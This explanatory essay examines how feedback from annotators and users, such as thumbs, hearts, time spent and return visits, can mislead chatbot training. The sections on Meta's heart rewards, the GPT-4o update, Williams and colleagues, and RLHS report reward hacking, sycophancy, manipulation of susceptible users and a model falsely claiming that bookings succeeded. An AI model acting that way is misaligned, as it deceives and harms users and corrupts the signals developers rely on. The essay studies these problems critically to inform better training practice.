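Errors are probably more common on close pairs in practice, as the repeated choices in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggest. However, annotators without a preference will be right about half the time, whereas Wu made every label in the group wrong. Guessing would make it harder for the model to learn the difference between the modest answer and the confident one. For the model to learn the wrong preference, annotators would have to share a habit, such as trusting a confident tone.

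### When errors average out

Defenders of current practice can accept that many individual labels are unreliable but argue that the errors largely average out. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) made this argument against Converse in *The Strength of Issues*. They attributed the unstable answers he found to measurement error in single survey questions, and found that averaging many questions on the same broad issue removed much of it. For example, if people's answers to one question correlate at only 0.4 when asked twice, averages of 20 such questions will correlate at 0.93, provided the errors are independent. Political scientists still disagree about how much of the instability measurement error explains, partly because people who know where the parties stand give much more stable answers.

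Averages of chatbot labels can be just as stable. *LLMAdBench* (2026) used human comparisons to measure which ways of placing advertisements in chatbot responses people prefer. When the researchers repeatedly split the labels into random halves, the two halves gave nearly the same preferences, with a reliability of about 0.97. A reward model also benefits from averaging, since it learns each feature's effect from thousands of pairs.

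Averaging labels doesn't remove errors that annotators share. Suppose 30% of annotators have a real preference, and 80% of those prefer answer A. The other 70% have no view.

| What annotators without a view do | Share of all labels for A |
|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 59% |
| Pick the longer answer, B, 70% of the time | 45% |

If they flip coins, A still wins, and more labels make this clearer. If they tend to pick the longer answer, B wins, and more labels only make the developer more confident in the wrong result. Random halves of the data would also both favor B, so high reliability doesn't rule out this bias.

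Another reply is that developers can include the errors in the model. If a share ε of labels is wrong at random, the probability of a label for A becomes

(1 − ε) × σ(Δ) + ε × (1 − σ(Δ)).

With 62% of labels for A and an ε of 30%, σ(Δ) is 80%, which recovers the original preference. More elaborate versions give each annotator or type of item its own error rate. But developers can't tell from the labels alone whether the 62% is a mixture of firm preferences and mistakes or an accurate record of mild preferences. They need outside evidence about ε, which consistency tests can help supply. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models are useful, but argue that answers with no information about someone's values and answers that depend on the wording need different treatment.

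Many comparisons are easy. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 chatbot responses, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.967. Harder tasks produce more disagreement. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts compared long research reports and agreed on 71% of judgements. They agreed more about law and science than about the arts and daily life. A developer with a limited budget could therefore run consistency tests mainly on subjective topics.

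### Letting people abstain

The easiest fix is to give annotators more response options. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), annotators could call two answers a tie. In 63% of pairwise disagreements among the five annotators kept for the analysis, one had called a tie and the other had picked a better answer. When both picked a better answer, they agreed well. If the form had required a choice, some of those ties would have become arbitrary labels.

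A tie means that the two scores should be close, and a developer can train on it by counting it as half a vote for each answer. "I can't judge" gives no information about the scores, so the developer should leave that label out. Ghafouri and colleagues advise against penalising people who say they are unsure, and suggest checking which items many people are unsure about. But an annotator paid by the item could choose "I can't judge" to avoid reading.

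Developers can discard weak preferences after collecting them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only "much better" choices because the others were so unstable, which left 291 of 821 judgements. This gives cleaner labels but removes the close pairs, from which a model would learn finer distinctions.

### Asking people to deliberate

Wu proposes having annotators state their criteria before they choose, but has not tested this. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking annotators to rate qualities such as accuracy, completeness and clarity separately, or telling them to put accuracy ahead of fluency. Annotators who all use the same criteria should be less affected by whatever comes to mind first. However, if the developer decides how much each criterion counts, the final label records the developer's priorities as well as the annotator's.

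Deliberation may also create a preference. This can be acceptable, since people often want to think before they decide. Repeating the comparison a week later would show whether the new preference lasts.

### Showing people what the model inferred

A choice rarely shows which feature of an option mattered. Someone may pick a film for its humour, and a model may infer that they like its historical setting. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) let people see and correct such inferences.

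The researchers had a language model list reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then group the reasons into ten dimensions, such as emotional depth or humour for films. They scored every option on each dimension. After each choice, some participants saw the three most relevant conclusions about their preferences in plain language. One group could keep or remove each conclusion, and another could adjust it on a five-step scale from wanting to skip a feature to loving it.

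The edits then guide the fitted preferences. To the usual loss, the researchers add

(τ/2) × Σ(*w* − *m*)²,

where *w* is the fitted weight on a dimension, *m* is the weight that the person's edits suggest, and τ sets how much the edits count. The sum runs over all ten dimensions. If someone has made few choices, the edits largely determine the weights, but as choices accumulate they matter less.

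In two experiments, 450 people each made 20 choices about moral dilemmas and 449 did the same for films. Even without edits, using the ten named dimensions instead of ten random ones improved predictions of people's other choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The table shows how much edits added.

| Type of edit | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
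| Adjust on a scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

In all four cases, people preferred the summaries that included their edits, even when keeping or removing conclusions about films did not improve accuracy. So a person's approval of a summary is not enough to show that it describes them well. Wu's participants also accepted and defended choices they had not made, so people may agree with a plausible conclusion simply because the system presents it as theirs. Developers should check edited preferences against choices withheld from the model, as Wojtowicz and colleagues did.

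The method is also harder to apply to chatbots. The researchers produced 15 dimensions for chatbot responses, including conciseness and emotional resonance, but these captured only 6% of the variation, compared with about 15% for films and dilemmas. They did not test whether people's edits would help for chatbots.

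## Learning from the feedback users give for free

People who ask a chatbot about their own lives usually care about the answer, and they know things about their situation that no annotator could. A woman who wants help with an email to her landlord can judge the draft better than a contractor who has never met either of them. Companies can record her reaction, and those of millions of other users, at very little cost. But most users never react, and those who do often press a button before they know whether the answer helped.

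### What each signal costs the user

A thumbs-up, thumbs-down or heart is costless feedback, because the user keeps the same answer whichever button they press. Accepting a suggested edit has an opportunity cost, because the user gives up what they would have written instead. Time spent and return visits also have an opportunity cost, because the user could have done something else with that time.

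| Signal | What the user gives up | What it may show | What else can produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | One press | The answer pleased or annoyed them | Mood, or a wish to complain |
| Heart or other reaction | One press | They felt warmly about the answer | A polite way to end the chat |
| Accepted edit or line of code | Their own version | The suggestion looked usable | Accepting it now to fix it later |
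| Time spent | Other uses of the time | Interest | Confusion, or long answers |
| Return visit | Other uses of the time, and rival products | They expect it to be worth coming back | Habit, or a subscription already paid for |

Feedback that takes more time or effort to give isn't always better evidence. A programmer has a reason to read a line of code before accepting it, but can undo the choice in a second, and a bug may take weeks to appear. Whether the line is still in the program a month later would be better evidence of its quality than the click that accepted it. People can also spend time on something because it tempts them, rather than because they value it.

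### Who presses the button

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 chats, of which 700 please the user and 300 do not. If 2% of the pleased users and 1% of the others rate the chat, the company gets 14 thumbs up and 3 thumbs down. About 82% of the ratings are positive, even though 70% of the chats pleased the user.

In general, the odds of a thumbs up among the ratings are the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the two response rates. Here the true odds are 700 to 300, or 2.33, and the ratio is 2, which gives 4.67. If the ratio is the same across versions of the chatbot, the company will overestimate every version but still rank them correctly.

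The ranking can be wrong if some versions make users more likely to press a button. Suppose a chattier version pleases only 600 of 1,000 users, but 4% of those 600 press thumbs up because its tone encourages a friendly response. If 1% of the other 400 press thumbs down, as before, the version gets 24 thumbs up and 4 thumbs down. Its measured approval is 86%, so the company would replace the better version with the worse one.

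#### Telling careful users from careless ones

Users who do respond may not have read closely. ChatGPT sometimes shows people two answers to their own question and asks which they prefer, but nobody pays them to compare the answers carefully. OpenAI also can't easily use golden questions or repeated pairs to check whether they did, because users write the prompts.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other. Careful users should then pick the stronger model's answer more often than careless ones do. If μ is the share of comparisons in which a careful person would prefer the stronger model, and η is how attentive a user is, from 0 to 1, the user picks the stronger model with probability

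½ + η(μ − ½).

With μ at 74%, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time, and a user with an η of 0.2 picks it 55% of the time. Over 50 comparisons, chance typically shifts the observed rates by only six or seven percentage points, so the company can usually tell the two users apart. The algorithm starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies across users. It combines that guess with each user's picks to estimate their attentiveness, uses the estimates to improve the guess, and repeats.

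The company has to estimate μ separately, because a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive if μ is 60%, or barely attentive if μ is 100%. Cai and Li suggest estimating it by having engineers or language experts label a few tens of comparisons.

They tested the method on 400 simulated users, with a reward model making the careful choices. The method filters users rather than weighting them. Dropping the least attentive fifth before training a model with DPO raised its win rate against the original model by 1 to 6 percentage points. When both answers came from the same model, filtering made no difference, because careful and careless users were equally likely to pick either answer.

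The filter could misclassify real users. An attentive person who asks only easy questions, which both models answer well, will pick each model about half the time and look careless. So will someone who reads closely but prefers the weaker model's plain style. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking their prompts into account, which would help with the easy questions. But a careful reader who enjoys flattery can pass the filter, so it does not remove a bias that attentive users share.

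### What Meta's chatbot learned from hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how Meta trained a language model to earn the heart-shaped "love" reactions that users can leave on messages from its Meta AI chatbot. Users left hearts on only about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples, including 100,000 with hearts, to predict whether a message would get a heart.

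The training data counted every message without a heart as a negative example, including messages that users liked but did not react to. The reward model therefore estimates the chance that a message pleases a user multiplied by the chance that a pleased user presses the heart. Suppose a tax answer pleases 90% of users and 0.05% of those press the heart, while a warm goodbye pleases 60% and 0.5% of those press it. The goodbye is nearly seven times as likely to get a heart, even though it pleases fewer people.

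Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were linked to user retention. When the share of hearts in a new user's first-day feedback was ten percentage points higher, the user's odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs up, the figure was 5%. These are correlations, and people who already like a product may be more likely both to leave hearts and to return.

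Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts that users left. But the researchers had not directly trained any of these versions to earn hearts, so the test could not show whether the reward model would still predict hearts once a chatbot had learned to exploit it.

They then trained three versions of a model. All three used a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness score based on annotators' comparisons and 0.3 on a safety score, but they differed in the weight on predicted hearts. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions in an A/B test.

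| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 280 more hearts per million messages. The model got them by producing about 21,000 more responses containing "bye". Users often leave a heart as they finish a chat, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so the model learned to end chats itself. In one case, it replied to a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

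The replies became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely like being refused. Han and colleagues say hearts increased "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the helpfulness score fell 16%, which is hard to reconcile with that description.

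### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with or flattered users at the expense of accuracy. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and gives no measurements that separate the effects of the changes, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the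 ratings.

The case is clearer evidence about testing. OpenAI ran A/B tests with a small number of users, measuring thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and patterns of use. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on those measures whether or not its advice had improved. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy, and the company launched the model because users seemed to like it.

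In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In its fuller account, OpenAI also committed to adding tests for sycophancy and to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good.

### How training enlarges a bias

Training against a reward model can help at first and then do harm, because a model trained hard enough can learn to give answers that the reward model scores too highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, before the recent work on user signals.

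Suppose a user states a false belief, and a language model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. Every correction has a reward of 1. Of the agreeing answers, 95% have a reward of 0, but the other 5% are so charming that the reward model gives them 3. The average reward is therefore 1 for corrections and 0.15 for agreeing answers. As before, λ is the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a lower λ means stronger optimisation. The formula for the optimal policy gives these results.

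| Training | Chance that the model agrees with the false belief |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| λ = 1 | 15% |
| λ = 0.5 | 42% |
| λ = 0.25 | 97% |

Gentle training reduces sycophancy because corrections score higher on average. Stronger training increases it because the exponential in the formula gives enormous weight to the few highest scores, which belong to sycophantic responses. A developer who tested only the gentle version would conclude that the reward model was safe to use.

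Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general result behind this example. Optimisation multiplies the odds of agreeing by the average of exp(*r*/λ) over agreeing answers, divided by the same average over corrections. Sycophancy rises exactly when this ratio is above one. When optimisation is weak, whether it rises depends only on which group has the higher average reward.

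The paper then traces the average reward to the preferences of the people who supply the labels. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the reward favours agreement when the log odds that people prefer an agreeing answer to a correction are positive on average. The reward can therefore differ from what most people prefer. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the false belief is obviously dangerous. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, yet the average log odds are −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction, because the strong preference in the tenth pair outweighs the mild preferences in the other nine.

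Shapira and colleagues tested how often existing reward models favour agreement. They added a user's mistaken view to factual questions, for instance by suggesting a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts.

The researchers next had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less common on the others. Optimisation therefore strengthens whichever tendency the reward model already has, whether towards flattery or away from it.

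#### Users who judge answers to their own questions

Shapira and colleagues suspect that user feedback will make this bias worse. Someone who believes a myth may prefer the answer that repeats it, and the person who wrote a prompt is more likely than an unrelated annotator to share the belief it expresses. The researchers call this a conjecture and have not tested it. A direct test would give the same pairs of answers to the people who wrote the prompts and to people who did not, then compare how often each group preferred the answer that agreed with the prompt.

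They also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of answers that agree with a false belief. In the example with λ = 0.5, a penalty of about 0.53 would bring the chance of agreement from 42% back to 20%. They prove that this penalty makes the smallest change to the trained policy, measured by KL divergence, that stops training from increasing sycophancy.

The penalty would leave the original 20% in place. It also requires a program that can tell when a user is wrong and when an answer agrees with them, and implied agreement is hard to detect. Shapira and colleagues did not test their version, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy.

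### Why people approve of bad advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments showing that people can prefer advice that worsens their judgement. The researchers first compared 11 language models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. In posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

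They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute based on such a post and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other.

| Effect of endorsement, compared with criticism | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
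|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% and −21% | −10% |

Participants also rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the real conversations, they were 13% more inclined to use the endorsing chatbot again. A company that trained on their ratings would therefore get a more sycophantic model, and if it judged the model by whether users planned to return, it would think the model had improved.

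The evidence of harm is stronger for the imagined disputes, where other people had agreed that the person was in the wrong. Nobody independently judged the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel surer of themselves. The researchers also compared the flattering chatbot with one that criticised people, because they found that readers often took neutral replies as support. The comparison therefore can't show whether people would prefer flattery to a response that took no side.

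Telling participants that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect on their judgement. The effect was also the same whether the tone was warm or neutral. Making a sycophantic model sound less enthusiastic would therefore probably leave the main problem in place.

### Models that learn whom to flatter

A model can use what a user's messages reveal about them to win their approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

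Some of the simulated users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and gave a thumbs up when they got it. At first the researchers made every user behave this way, and the model soon learned to encourage them. When the researchers made only 2% of the users behave this way, the model learned to encourage those users while giving the others sensible advice.

To see why training favours this, suppose most users approve of good advice 90% of the time and harmful advice 10% of the time, while the susceptible 2% approve of good advice 30% of the time and harmful advice 90% of the time.

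| What the model does | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 88.8% |
| Gives everyone harmful advice | 11.6% |
| Gives harmful advice only to susceptible users | 90.0% |

The company would see approval rise by about one percentage point, which looks like a small improvement. Annotators are less exposed to this kind of targeting, because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer.

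In another task, the user asked the model to book something, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because users gave worse feedback when it reported the error.

Williams and colleagues tried adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data, but this had little effect on the harmful advice, even when the examples made up as much as three quarters of the data. Having another language model discard harmful chats before training often helped, but in the booking task it led to subtler manipulation, with the trained model no longer falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but talking people out of the trip instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the problem, particularly when only a few users were susceptible.

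The researchers simulated all the users and designed them to reward bad behaviour. In the main experiment, the susceptible users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible, although the result held when the researchers removed those hints. The study therefore shows that training can teach a model to find and exploit a small group of susceptible users, but it doesn't measure how many such people use chatbots or how often they would press thumbs up.

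### When people stay longer but benefit less

Time spent avoids some of the problems with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the company can record it even for people who never press a button. But people may spend time on things they wish they could stop using. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) introduces its model of online platforms with the example of a host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest finish it, though the guest may wish they could stop eating them.

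In their model, a person looks at a series of items, such as videos. After each one, there is a probability *q* that the person still gets something out of continuing. Once they are done, they would like to leave, but each item has a probability *p* of tempting them into another. An item is worth *v* on average while they are still interested and nothing afterwards. It also takes time that would be worth *W* elsewhere. The expected number of items per visit is

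1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*),

and the expected net benefit is

(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

The first part of each formula covers the items the person wants, and the second covers those they watch only because they are tempted. The table uses *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
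| Much more tempting | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As tempting as the person will accept | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

In the last two rows, the person watches ten items per visit, but the benefit is 0 in one case and 10 in the other, so the company cannot use the length of the visit to tell these cases apart. If it makes the content any more tempting than in the fourth row, the person stops coming and time spent falls from ten items to none. Maximising time spent therefore leaves this person with no net benefit, even though the company only wanted to make them happy.

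In the model, if more tempting items are also more enjoyable, the net benefit can rise with temptation before it falls. The model is theoretical and assumes that people correctly predict how much a visit will benefit them, including the time they will waste. Someone who keeps underestimating how long they will stay could keep visiting even though it leaves them worse off.

A chatbot that ended every answer with an intriguing offer could lengthen conversations in the same way. Meta's model learned nearly the opposite habit because hearts rewarded it for ending conversations. So the choice of signal can determine which bad habit a model learns.

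### Asking after the outcome is known

Users would give better feedback if they knew how things had turned out. Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to provide this information during training. In the paper's main task, a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products whose features only the chatbot can see. The customer might need a television with 8K resolution. A chatbot rewarded as soon as the conversation ends has an incentive to claim that a product has this feature even if it doesn't.

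With hindsight simulation, another language model plays the customer, decides what to buy, and learns whether the product meets the requirement before giving feedback. Overpromising by the chatbot can still affect what the customer buys, but the product's real features determine whether it meets the requirement.

Liang and colleagues trained one model on immediate feedback and another on hindsight feedback, both from simulated customers. They then tested the two models with 200 people, who rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether the product met their needs.

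| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two models almost equally before they knew the outcome, so an A/B test based on those ratings would have missed the difference.

This is strong evidence that early ratings can reward false promises, but the outcome of shopping for a product with one clear requirement is much easier to simulate than that of a career change or an argument with a brother. The participants also made no real purchases. Those who decided not to buy got no further information, so a chatbot would not have lost points in the second rating for talking someone out of a suitable television.

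A single outcome can also be misleading, because good advice sometimes turns out badly. Simulation helps here because developers can run the same decision many times and average the results.

### Surveys and return visits

Companies can instead wait for the real outcome and then ask users about it. A tax assistant could ask in the summer whether the return it helped with in the spring went through. Users would know more by then, but they might have forgotten what the assistant told them.

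A survey of randomly chosen users also reduces the uncertainty caused by people who don't respond. In the earlier example, 17 users out of 1,000 pressed a button, and 14 of them were pleased. With no assumptions about the other 983, the true approval rate could be anywhere from 1.4% to 99.7%. If the company surveyed 1,000 users at random, got 600 replies and found 420 people pleased, the range would be 42% to 82%. The company could narrow this still wide range by following up with some of the people who had not replied.

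Kleinberg and colleagues note that surveys produce far less data than recorded behaviour, so they suggest using surveys to check what the behaviour means. A company could survey users to see whether those with longer visits are more satisfied, or compare how long people stay with how long they wanted to stay. It could also suggest a break during a visit. If many people leave at that point, temptation was probably keeping them there.

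Return visits may be better evidence of what users want than visit length, because people are more likely to think about whether to open an app than about whether to watch one more video. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a change that makes visits longer but less frequent is a sign that the content has become too tempting.

However, people can only stay away from bad advice if they find out it was bad. A customer who buys the wrong television finds out when it arrives, but someone whose chatbot tells them they were right in a quarrel may lose a friend and blame the friend rather than the advice. Cheng and colleagues' participants said they were more likely to return to the sycophantic chatbot, though nobody followed them to see whether they did. If users do return, using retention as feedback could reinforce the problem that OpenAI hoped to solve by looking at long-term satisfaction.

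Retention is also hard to use in training. A person who leaves after 40 conversations gives the developer one signal about hundreds of answers, and may have left because of the price. Han and colleagues caution that long-term signals like this can be much harder to predict from a model's responses than hearts.

### Limiting the weight of user signals

If developers train on thumbs or hearts anyway, they can give them a small weight alongside other rewards. Meta's version with a weight of 0.1 had fewer problems than the 0.3 version, and Han and colleagues saw no repeated goodbyes in it. But responses containing "bye" still nearly tripled, and the helpfulness score fell by 4%. The GPT-4o case suggests that a safe weight can become unsafe when other parts of the training change, so developers would have to recheck it with each update.

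Han and colleagues suggest counting predicted hearts only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score. A chatbot could then still earn a heart for a kind goodbye at the end of a conversation, but not for ending it early. They have not tested this, and it would work only if the helpfulness score came from people or programs that could spot a pleasing but unhelpful answer.

Developers can also use the feedback to find problems without training on it. As OpenAI observes, a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, so staff can read a sample of those chats to find out what. They would also need to read some chats with a thumbs up, because a user who enjoyed being flattered has no reason to give a thumbs down.
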